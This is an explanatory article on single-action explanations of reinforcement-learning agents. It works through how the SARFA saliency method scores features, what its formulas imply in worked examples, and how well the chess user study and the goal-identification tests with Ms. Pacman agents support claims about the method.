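# Single-action explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: how SARFA works and whether people can infer goals from it

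## What it means to explain one action of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of today's agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why the agent went left and not right. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to supply such reasons, and much of the field focuses on one decision at a time. A single-action explanation tells a person why an agent takes a particular action in a particular state. It may be an image that marks the parts of the screen that led to the action, or only a sentence that states the action. Whether a person can infer the agent's goal from it is a separate question, and a pressing one for anyone who has to check an agent before relying on it.

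### The basic terms, in one game

Atari's Ms. Pacman is a common example in this field, and this section uses it to explain all the terms. The player steers Ms. Pacman through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. When she eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them too.

The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment. In an Atari game, this is the last few screens. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) used the last four frames in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, since a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. An *action* is a press of the controls, such as up or left. After each action, the game returns a new screen and a *reward*, a number that in the ordinary game is the change in the score. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

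An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every step would play badly, because it would walk into a ghost for the sake of a dot. Training therefore aims at the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. This sum is the *discounted return*:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues set it to 0.99 in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018). At that value, a dot worth 1 now is worth about 0.67 if it is 40 steps away and about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away.

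The *Q-value* attaches this sum to a choice. It is the total future reward, discounted over time, that an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state and following its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Suppose Ms. Pacman stands at a junction and the agent's Q-values are 6.3 for right, 5.8 for up and 2.1 for left, where a ghost is waiting. (The numbers are invented.) A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes right. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs the Q-values for all actions in a single pass.

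A Q-value, though, combines all expected future rewards into a single number. The 6.3 might come from half a dozen dots along the corridor or from a blue ghost some way off, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Any method that uses only Q-values has this limit.

### One game, several goals

A researcher can reward the agent with something other than the game's own score, because the reward function, which assigns a number to what happens in the game, is code that anyone can rewrite. An agent's goal can therefore be defined precisely as the reward function it was trained to maximise, put into words when people have to read it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that a reward function can define any goal-driven task if it is positive when the agent meets the goal and zero or negative otherwise.

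Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, wrote four reward functions for Ms. Pacman and trained a separate DQN agent on each:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

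"Lose a life" is mathematically as good a goal as the others, even though it seems perverse. With γ = 0.99 and no reward counted after death, the returns under "survive" are about 4.8 for dying after 10 steps and 31.7 for dying after 100, so the agent prefers the longer life. Under "lose a life" the returns are −4.8 and −31.7, so the agent does best by finding a ghost quickly. Changing the sign of the reward reverses the agent's preferences, even though the maze, the ghosts and the controls stay the same.

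Smaller changes to the reward also make agents behave very differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pacman agents with different weights on the game's sources of reward. Their "blue-ghost" agent scored 2,036 points on average and lasted 708 steps, while the "fear-ghosts" agent scored 944 and lasted 6,490 steps.

Defining a goal this way gives researchers a right answer, which is rare in the study of explanations. They know which reward function they used, so they can check whether a reader of the explanation has identified it. However, an agent may pursue its goal badly. Towers and colleagues watched videos of their own agents and saw them occasionally make moves that served the assigned goal poorly. If a reader misjudges such an agent's goal, the cause may be the agent's play rather than the explanation.

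### Explaining a decision and explaining a policy

Researchers distinguish *local* explanations, which concern the agent's choice in one state, from *global* or policy-level ones, which describe how it behaves across states. A global explanation might be a decision tree that imitates the network and whose branches a person can follow, or it might be a video of the agent's behavior. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed people summary videos made by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects stretches of an agent's play. They also noted that local explanations pose a problem because someone has to decide which states to explain. A game of Ms. Pacman involves hundreds of decisions, and a reader will see explanations of only a handful.

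*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), the most recent large count of the literature, lists 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that so few works explain sequences because the field grew out of research on explaining classifiers, the programs that sort images or texts into categories. Most methods for explaining classifiers explain either one output or the whole model, and a classifier has no sequence of actions to explain.

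Of the 90 works on single actions, some justify the action by its expected outcome, such as the state or rewards that should follow. Others report which features of the current state mattered to the choice. Saulières counts 54 works of this second kind, 32 of which use saliency maps.

### How saliency maps reached game-playing agents

A saliency map is a picture of the input in which the parts that most influence the output are highlighted, usually as a heat map laid over the image. The idea comes from image classification. Given a photograph and a category, say "dog", a classifier computes a score for that category. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of the photograph by their influence on the score. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to any particular photograph a straight-line approximation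 will do:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b$$

Here *I* is the image written as a list of pixel values, and *w* contains the derivative of the score with respect to each of them. If a pixel has a large derivative, positive or negative, a slight change to it moves the score a lot, and the map shows it as bright. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a cruder alternative in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered parts of the image and watched how the classifier's output changed. Covering a patch is a *perturbation*, a change made to one part of the input to see how the output responds. This method only requires running the network again, without access to its internals.

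An agent that plays from the screen is also a network that turns an image into scores, so Simonyan and colleagues' method needed little adaptation. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied it to an agent for the driving game Enduro. The agent's network estimated separately how good the situation was and how much the choice of action mattered. The map for the choice of action lit up when a car was immediately in front and showed little when the road was clear.

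Iyer and colleagues made the substitution explicit by putting the Q-value of the chosen action where the category score had been. They found the resulting pixel maps hard to read. In their Ms. Pacman example the agent goes right, and the map gives a vague region of brightness that does not settle which objects were behind the move. So they turned to perturbation, painting over one object at a time in the background colour and subtracting:

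$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. Return to the junction, where "right" had a Q-value of 6.3. If erasing a row of dots lowers it to 4.0, the dots score +2.3 and count as good for the move. If erasing a distant ghost raises it to 7.0, the ghost scores −0.7 and counts as bad.

Greydanus and colleagues also objected to derivatives, because they can point towards changes that have no physical meaning and produce images that would never occur in the game. Painting over part of the image with a grey square is also a problem, because the square is a new object with edges and a colour. The researchers instead blurred a small patch, which gives the agent less information about what is there.

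SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) is also a perturbation method. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued that earlier perturbation methods also highlight features that matter to other actions or to the position in general, so they designed a score tied to the action the agent chose.

When a network classifies a photograph, the category is its whole answer. A saliency map marks the parts of the picture that led the network to label it a dog, and a person can see the dog too. An agent's action in a game is one step in a long course of play, and the reason for it may lie a hundred steps ahead, so the map can't highlight it on the current screen.

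### Three questions a user may ask

"Why did it do that?" is really several questions. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives the example of a chess move that captures a rook. One can explain it by the capture, by the fact that the rook was defending the king, or by the checkmate that the player is preparing. All three can be true of the same move, and they differ in how far ahead they look. For an agent like the one in Ms. Pacman it helps to separate the following:

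- *Which inputs mattered for this action?* The answer is a list or a picture: these dots, that ghost.
- *What will the agent do next?* The answer is an action, or a short run of them.
- *What is the agent trying to achieve?* The answer is a goal, in the sense of a reward function.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose tests for the questions about the agent's next action and about its goal. They doubt that success on the first question carries over to the second. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher would have to go through hundreds of explanations and might still not see the larger rationale. They also mention an intermediate question, about the agent's sub-goal over the next handful of actions, but know of no objective way to establish the right answer.

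SARFA and the other saliency methods show which inputs mattered to the agent's choice of action. An Optimal Action Description (OAD) is a sentence that states only the agent's next action, so the reader doesn't have to predict it. Neither kind of explanation states the agent's goal.

Developers of saliency methods nonetheless offer them for wider use. Puri and colleagues present SARFA as a way to understand agents' behaviour, and call interpretation an important step before deploying agents on real-world problems. Iyer and colleagues list trust, debugging and certification among the reasons for wanting transparency. Researchers who use the maps routinely infer more than that a region mattered. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and in 87% of them the researchers had inferred some feature of the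 agent's learned policy from the map.

Greydanus and colleagues give the most attractive example of this. Some of their half-trained Ms. Pacman agents kept running into ghosts, and the saliency maps showed no sign that the agents were tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they noticed that being caught brought a reward of zero rather than a penalty. The maps did help them debug the agents and connect what the maps showed to a goal, but they found the missing penalty by looking at the rewards, which a person who has only the map cannot do.

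One way to test how well a person can infer an agent's goal is to show them a state and an explanation and ask them to pick the goal from a fixed list. Scores on this test, called *goal identification*, are hard to interpret without the *chance level*, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With four goals that are each correct equally often, chance level is 25%. This holds even if people favor some answers. Somebody who always answers "survive" is right a quarter of the time, and any other habit that ignores the explanation gives the same average. Chance level differs in other tests, such as predicting Ms. Pacman's next move when she can only go left or right, where a blind guess is right half the time.

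Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 people and the four Ms. Pacman goals. Participants chose the correct goal 22.5% of the time when they saw SARFA maps and 28.7% of the time when they saw only a sentence stating the agent's next action.

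## How SARFA scores each part of the input

The maps those participants saw come from a short calculation on the agent's Q-values. Puri and colleagues need no access to anything else, so they can apply SARFA to a neural network or to Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible moves. The procedure starts from a state *s* in which a greedy agent picks an action, written â. It treats the state as a set of features, such as the 64 squares of a chessboard or the pixels of an Atari screen, and then runs a loop:

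1. Change one feature, for instance by taking the piece off one square. This gives a new state *s′*.
2. Give *s′* to the agent and read off the Q-values of all actions that are legal in both states.
3. Compare the new Q-values with the old ones and turn the difference into a single number, the saliency *S[f]* of the feature *f*.
4. Put the feature back and repeat with the next one.
5. Once every feature has a score, shade each one accordingly and lay the shading over the picture.

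Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues use the same loop. SARFA's contribution is in step 3, the comparison.

### The scores that came before

Greydanus and colleagues worked with agents that have no Q-values. Their network gives a probability for each action and, separately, one estimate *V(s)* of the future reward to expect from the current state. They therefore defined two scores, one for the policy and one for the value:

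$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(s) - \pi_u(s')\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s) - V(s')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of *logits*, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. The policy score squares the change in each logit and adds up the squares. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because they gave sharper maps. For agents that output Q-values, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) replaces the logits with the Q-values.

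The subtraction that Iyer and colleagues use, $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$, involves only the chosen action.

Puri and colleagues argue against both with one chess position. It is White's turn, and Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6 in chess notation), trapping Black's queen and a rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop there. A map that explains Bb6 should mark the knight and the two trapped pieces.

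White's own queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays. The Q-value of Bb6 falls, so the queen counts as important under Iyer and colleagues' score. *V(s)* and all the action values fall too, so it also counts as important under Greydanus and colleagues' scores.

The other troublesome piece is a black pawn on c6. Removing it makes a different bishop move, Bb4, more attractive but does not change the value of Bb6. The policy score adds up changes over all actions, so it highlights the pawn, even though the pawn has nothing to do with why Bb6 is good. Iyer and colleagues' score would be zero here because Q(s, Bb6) stays the same, so the pawn is a problem only for the policy score.

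Puri and colleagues write the policy score with the policy π, whereas the original uses logits. If π means the final probabilities, an equal fall in every logit leaves π unchanged, and the white queen would score zero. Their criticism about the queen holds for the logit version and for the value score.

### Specificity

Puri and colleagues ask two things of a score. *Specificity* means that a feature should score high only if changing it hurts the chosen action more than it hurts the others. To measure this they put the Q-values through a *softmax*, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

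$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

A greedy agent does not act at random, so *P* is not the probability that it will play â. It is a measure of how well â stands against the alternatives. The first ingredient of SARFA is the fall in this relative standing:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Suppose removing the white queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount *c*. Each exponential is then multiplied by $e^{-c}$, which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so Δp is zero. Removing the knight lowers the Q-value of Bb6 far more than those of other moves, so Δp is large.

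Huber and colleagues point out that a Q-value combines how good the current state is with how much better or worse a particular action is than the others. The softmax keeps only the comparison between actions. This is right for explaining a choice, but it can hide what the agent is after. For example, suppose Ms. Pacman can reach an energy pill in a far corner of the maze equally well by going right, up or left. Erasing the pill lowers all three Q-values equally, so Δp is zero and the pill stays dark on the map, even if the agent was trained to eat only energy pills.

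### Relevance

Δp can be large either because the chosen action has become worse or because a rival action has become better. The c6 pawn is an example of the second case. In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a plain-language walkthrough of the method, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain that removing the pawn lowers the relative value of Bb6 only because the value of Bb4 rises.

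*Relevance* is meant to catch this. A feature should score low if changing it alters the expected rewards of actions other than the chosen one. The method sets â aside and applies a softmax to the remaining actions:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,b)}} \qquad \text{for } a \neq \hat a$$

It then measures how far this distribution shifts when the feature changes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart:

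$$D = \sum_{a\neq\hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

Since *D* has no upper limit in general and Δp cannot exceed 1, Puri and colleagues convert *D* into a similarity *K* that runs from 1 (no shift among the other actions) down towards 0:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

$$S[f] = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

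A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so it suits a score that should be low if either input is low. An ordinary average would be unsuitable because it would give a score of 0.5 to a feature with no effect, for which Δp = 0 and K = 1.

### A worked example

An example agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. It picks the first action, whose relative standing *P* is 0.665. Removing each of three features changes the Q-values in a different way. In the table, the value score uses the highest Q-value as *V*, as for a greedy agent, and the policy score uses the Q-values as logits.

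| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | Iyer and colleagues | Greydanus and colleagues, policy | Greydanus and colleagues, value | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action falls | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Only the third action rises | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

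The top row shows the white queen, which SARFA scores as its designers intended. The middle row shows the knight. The other two actions keep their values, so D = 0 and K = 1, and the score depends only on Δp. The value score is the same for all three features.

The bottom row shows the pawn. The distribution over the other two actions goes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.12, 0.88), which gives D = 0.83. By the definition of relevance, a shift this big should give the feature a low score, but it scores 0.48, barely less than the feature that acts on the chosen action directly. With K held at 1 it would have scored 0.59, so the relevance term lowers the score by about a fifth. Iyer and colleagues' simple subtraction gives the feature a score of zero, as the definition requires.

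The relevance term is least effective when the competing action is the one the agent came closest to choosing. If the second action's value rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the distribution over the alternatives changes little, because the second action already dominated them. D is 0.17, K is 0.85 and the SARFA score is 0.55. A feature that works entirely through another action therefore outscores the one that works through the chosen action.

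A more extreme change does not help much either. However far the third action rises, D cannot exceed 1.31 in this example, because that action started with 27% of the remaining distribution and ln(1/0.27) is about 1.31. K therefore stays above 0.43, and the score levels off near 0.52. The relevance term drops sharply only when the perturbation promotes an action that started with a tiny share of the remaining distribution. If the third action had started with a thousandth, K could fall to about 0.13.

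This limit depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Puri and colleagues put the perturbed state first, while Huber and colleagues, restating the method, put the original state first. For the bottom row of the table, the score is 0.48 with Puri's order and 0.46 with Huber's. If the third action's value rises to 10, however, the scores are 0.52 and 0.24. Two implementations of SARFA can therefore produce noticeably different maps for the same decision.

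Whether the pawn *should* score low is debatable. A ghost that blocks the left-hand corridor does not change the value of going right, but it is a good reason to go right instead of left. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that methods borrowed from image classification explain the chosen action but leave out why the agent preferred it to the others, which is often what people want to know. SARFA falls awkwardly between these two kinds of explanation. It gives a middling score to features that make an alternative action worse, because Δp counts them but the relevance term lowers their score. A reader who sees a moderately bright ghost cannot tell whether it makes the chosen action good or an alternative bad.

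Chen and colleagues' remedy is to compute the attribution for every action and assign each feature to the action it supports most. The Q-values already contain the information needed for this comparison. In the bottom row of the table, they show that the feature affects only the third action, but the single score for the chosen action does not preserve this information.

### Scale, sign and the two-action case

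Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies all Q-values by ten. The best action stays the same, but the SARFA scores change because the softmax depends on the absolute gaps between Q-values. The next table shows two features that affect only the chosen action. Removing one lowers that action's Q-value by three quarters, so it no longer ranks first, while removing the other lowers it by a quarter and leaves it in first place.

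| Original Q-values | Score if the chosen action loses three quarters of its value | Score if it loses a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.997 | 0.01 |

When the Q-values are small, every score is low. When they are large, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the highest-valued action, so a feature scores near 1 if removing it makes a different action rank highest and near 0 otherwise, which leaves few intermediate shades on the map. A researcher could control this by dividing the Q-values by a constant before the softmax, but the published formula has no such constant. The scale matters in chess, where engines commonly report evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, because entering an advantage of one and a half pawns as 150 gives a very different map from entering it as 1.5.

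Huber and colleagues saw Q-values of around 1 in some states of Pac-Man and around 50 in others, with the same agent. A higher level alone does not affect SARFA, because the softmax is unaffected by adding the same amount to every action's Q-value. But if the gaps between actions also widen, the same brightness in a saliency map means different things at different moments of one game, and it is even less comparable between agents trained on different reward functions.

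The Atari agents in the SARFA paper may avoid this problem. Puri and colleagues took the agents from Greydanus and colleagues, so the agents output logits and a state value, not Q-values. The paper does not specify what was used in place of Q-values. If it was the logits, *P* is the agent's actual probability of taking the action and its scale is not arbitrary.

When an agent has only two actions, the relevance term has no effect on how features rank. Only one alternative remains once the chosen action is set aside, so it has 100% of the remaining probability both before and after the change. D is therefore always 0, K is always 1, and the score reduces to 2Δp/(1 + Δp). If the chosen action has a Q-value of 2 and the alternative has a Q-value of 1, a feature scores 0.63 whether removing it lowers the chosen action's value to 0 or raises the alternative's to 3. The same happens in a chess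 position where only two moves are legal both before and after a piece is removed.

The relevance term also barely changes the scores of weak features, however many actions there are. If Δp is 0.05, halving K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.095 to 0.091. So in the faint regions of a map, relevant and irrelevant features get similar scores.

Puri and colleagues state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only when Δp is positive. In the earlier example of Ms. Pacman's junction, the Q-values were 6.3 for right, 5.8 for up and 2.1 for left. Erasing the row of dots lowered the value of going right to 4.0, and erasing the distant ghost raised it to 7.0. If the other two values stay the same, the dots score 0.65 and the ghost scores −0.35. These scores are sensible and have the same signs as those from Iyer and colleagues' subtraction.

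However, the formula can give meaningless scores when Δp is negative, because a harmonic mean is designed for positive numbers. As Δp approaches −K, the denominator approaches zero. With K = 0.3, a Δp of −0.2 gives a score of −1.2, and a Δp of −0.4 gives +2.4. In the second case, the brightest spot on the map would be a feature whose removal makes the chosen action *more* attractive. Neither the paper nor Huber and colleagues' restatement gives a rule for negative values. Replacing every negative score with zero would restore the stated range but hide everything that counted against the action.

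### What counts as removing a feature

The formulas assume the state has already been perturbed. According to Huber and colleagues, SARFA has no perturbation method of its own, and the choice of method depends on the game.

For chess and Go, Puri and colleagues remove one piece or stone at a time and skip any removal that leaves an illegal position. Removing a king is always illegal, so the two kings never get a score. A full chessboard has 30 other pieces, so a map takes at most 31 queries, including one for the original position. The formula can't score the piece that makes the move. If the move is Bb6, removing the bishop makes it illegal and leaves no Q-value to compare, so any score for the bishop must come from a separate rule.

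A more serious gap is that SARFA cannot score empty squares, because they have no piece to remove. An open line of squares is often the main reason for a chess move. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding pieces to empty squares as a future extension.

For Atari they use the blur from Greydanus and colleagues. It combines the original frame *I* with a blurred copy *A(I)*:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I\odot(1-M(i,j)) + A(I)\odot M(i,j)$$

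⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask *M* is a soft-edged spot centred on the pixel (*i*, *j*), close to 1 in the middle and fading to 0 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The agent gets the blurred copy near the centre and the original further out. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame. Their agents also have a memory of earlier frames, which stay sharp, so the map shows what the agent takes from the current screen but may not show what it remembers.

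Blurring around every pixel of an 80 × 80 Atari frame would take 6,400 queries. Sampling every fifth pixel in each direction cuts this to 256, and the resulting coarse map is then enlarged to the size of the screen. A smooth glow on an Atari saliency map comes partly from this enlargement, so its edges are a poor guide to the exact pixels involved.

Huber and colleagues also tried SARFA with black circles, which come close to deleting an object in most Atari games because the background is dark. Smaller circles give a more detailed map but take longer. With blurred circles, one map took 23.7 seconds at a radius of 1 pixel and 0.3 seconds at a radius of 10. Chen and colleagues describe another option, taken from Iyer and colleagues, in which a program first finds whole objects, such as ghosts, by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. The scores then apply to things that a person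 would name.

Any of these changes can produce a state that would never occur in play, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and the agent's Q-values for that state may not be meaningful.

All of them also work on one feature at a time, and Puri and colleagues warn that this can give incorrect maps when features depend on each other. Suppose a second white knight also protected b6. Removing either knight alone would leave the bishop safe, so Bb6 would keep its value and both knights would score zero, even though the move fails if both are removed.

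## What the chess tests of SARFA showed

A map can be useful even if the formula behind it has gaps. Puri and colleagues claim that people find SARFA's maps easier to interpret than those from earlier methods, and that the maps help skilled chess players solve puzzles. All their measurements come from chess, and they offer only example pictures for Go and the Atari games.

The chess maps explain the moves of Stockfish 10, which scores positions with a heuristic and did not learn by reinforcement learning. Puri and colleagues originally wanted to understand AlphaZero, which did learn that way, and their appendix has example maps for LeelaZero, a similar agent. SARFA works on either kind of program, but the evidence that the maps help people comes only from maps of Stockfish's moves.

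### The puzzle study

Forty chess players took part, with ratings between 1600 and 2000 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The researchers gave them fifteen puzzles, each with one correct move. A puzzle came either without a map or with a map made by one of three methods: SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, or that of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues recorded how many puzzles the players solved and how long they took:

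| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles with SARFA maps than with no map, and they were about 10 seconds faster. Accuracy and speed were both highest with SARFA maps.

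Players did worse with the other two maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused people by highlighting several pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. This suggests that players looked for a move involving the highlighted pieces, because all four accuracies would have been about the same if they had ignored the maps.

### Claims that do not match the table

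In the paper's table, the maps of Iyer and colleagues are far worse than no map, with less than half the accuracy and 25 seconds more per puzzle, but the paper's text calls them "marginally better".

The paper's introduction also states that SARFA improves accuracy by "nearly 25%" and cuts solving time by 31% "over existing approaches". The next table shows the gains calculated from the published figures.

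| SARFA compared with | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Gain in accuracy, relative | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 15.7 | 28% | 14% |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 31.6 | 77% | 6% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 47.8 | 194% | 34% |

None of these comparisons gives 25% for accuracy or 31% for time.

An earlier version of the paper, which called the method "focused feature saliency", explains most of the mismatch. In that version, Puri and colleagues tested fifteen players on ten puzzles. Players with the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved 59.51%, against 56.67% without a map, so "marginally better" was fair. Players with SARFA maps took 52.95 seconds, 32% less than the 77.53 seconds without a map. This is probably the source of the 31%, although it compares SARFA with no map rather than with existing approaches. The researchers later replaced some of the numbers but kept the sentences.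 The "nearly 25%" does not clearly follow from the earlier table either, where SARFA's relative gain in accuracy was 28% over no map and 22% over the maps of Iyer and colleagues.

The accuracy without a map (56.67%), the time without a map (77.53 seconds) and the accuracy with SARFA (72.41%) are also the same in both versions, even though the final version has more than twice as many players and 50% more puzzles. A larger study is very unlikely to reproduce three figures exactly, so some of the earlier results may have been carried over.

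This affects how much confidence the main result deserves. The paper reports no significance test or error bars, and it does not explain how the researchers divided players among the four conditions. For a rough check, suppose forty players each attempted fifteen puzzles and the conditions were equally common. Each percentage would then rest on 150 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SARFA's advantage over no map would run from about 5 to 26 percentage points, which excludes zero. If the two percentages instead come from the earlier study, each rests on 37 or 38 answers, and the interval runs from about −6 to 37, so the advantage could be due to chance. Both intervals treat every answer as independent, but answers from the same player tend to be right or wrong together, so the true intervals are probably wider.

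The players differed so much in strength that it matters how the researchers divided them among the conditions. Puri and colleagues give the puzzles' average difficulty as 1800. If puzzle ratings work like player ratings, a player rated 1600 should solve such a puzzle about 24% of the time, and a player rated 2000 about 76%. That range is as wide as the whole spread in the table. Differences in strength would largely cancel out if each player saw all four conditions, but if each saw only one, a few stronger players in the SARFA group could account for part of its lead.

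The result for the maps of Iyer and colleagues is even harder to interpret. It fell from 59.51% in the earlier version to 24.60% in the final one, too large a drop to attribute to chance under the same rough assumptions. The players, the puzzles or the maps must have changed in a way that affected the result. Puri and colleagues made these maps with their own implementation of the method, so they may have changed the code.

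It is still plausible that SARFA's maps help people solve chess puzzles, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A map that marks the right pieces should make a puzzle easier, and SARFA had the highest accuracy and the shortest time in both versions.

### Puzzles marked by experts

The second test compared the pieces SARFA marks with those that strong players consider important. Three experts rated above 2200 went through 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and marked the pieces that mattered for playing it. A piece counted as important if at least two of the three marked it. Puri and colleagues released these annotations as the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020).

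One way to compare a map with the experts' marks is to call every piece that scores above a cut-off salient. A *ROC curve* plots the share of expert-marked pieces above the cut-off against the share of unmarked pieces above it, as the cut-off is lowered. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

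SARFA had an AUC of 0.92 and a better curve than both earlier methods. This is a strong result, but a map with this AUC can still mislead. Suppose a position has 20 pieces besides the kings, and the experts marked four of them. That gives 64 pairs of one marked and one unmarked piece, and with an AUC of 0.92 the marked piece is brighter in about 59 of them. Four of the five errors could come from one irrelevant queen that is brighter than all four important pieces, and a player would probably look at that queen first.

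Puri and colleagues used the same puzzles to test the parts of the formula. They drew ROC curves for Δp alone (the fall in the chosen move's relative standing) and for K alone (the similarity among the other moves). They also tried combining the two with an ordinary average, a geometric mean and the minimum, but the harmonic mean did best.

K alone was bound to do badly, because a map based on it would give the highest scores to pieces that have no effect. Comparing SARFA with Δp alone is more informative because it isolates what the relevance term adds. SARFA outperformed Δp alone, which is evidence that the term improves the ranking of pieces in chess, even though it lowers the scores of irrelevant features only modestly in the worked example above.

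The last test was for robustness. Removing an unimportant piece should leave the rest of the map mostly unchanged. In each position, the researchers removed one random piece that the experts had not marked, recomputed the maps and again got an AUC of 0.92. They got the same figure after removing a random piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

This result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding. It removed only one piece from each position, and an average over 100 positions can stay the same while individual maps get better or worse. The second variant is also partly circular, because SARFA gives a piece a low score when removing it has little effect on the chosen move's standing.

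The dataset measures how closely SARFA agrees with experts who were thinking about the correct move. No one asked them what Stockfish relies on, so a high AUC shows that the maps look sensible to a strong player, but not whether they describe the engine correctly.

### The map as a hint

In a puzzle with one correct move, a strong engine will normally play that move. SARFA computes its map for the move the engine chose, so a player who sees the map normally gets information derived from the answer.

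SARFA's map for the bishop move Bb6 highlights the two trapped pieces and the white knight. A player who sees these pieces highlighted can look for a protected square from which to attack the rook and the queen at once, and b6 is that square. The player can therefore nearly solve the puzzle without learning anything about how Stockfish found the move.

In another of Puri and colleagues' examples, the map reveals even more. Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the map highlights a white rook, a white bishop and the queen, so the player can see which piece to move. The black king must capture the queen, and the rook then gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop guards the king's escape square. The map shows none of this sequence. The researchers explained it in words, but a player in the study would have had to work it out.

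Knowing which pieces to ignore also helps. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) measured how much each piece contributes to an engine's evaluation of a position by averaging over many combinations of removed pieces. In one puzzle, a white knight contributed very little, and Spinnato suggests that a player could set it aside and concentrate on the other pieces. This advice is useful for solving the puzzle, whether or not it helps the player understand the engine.

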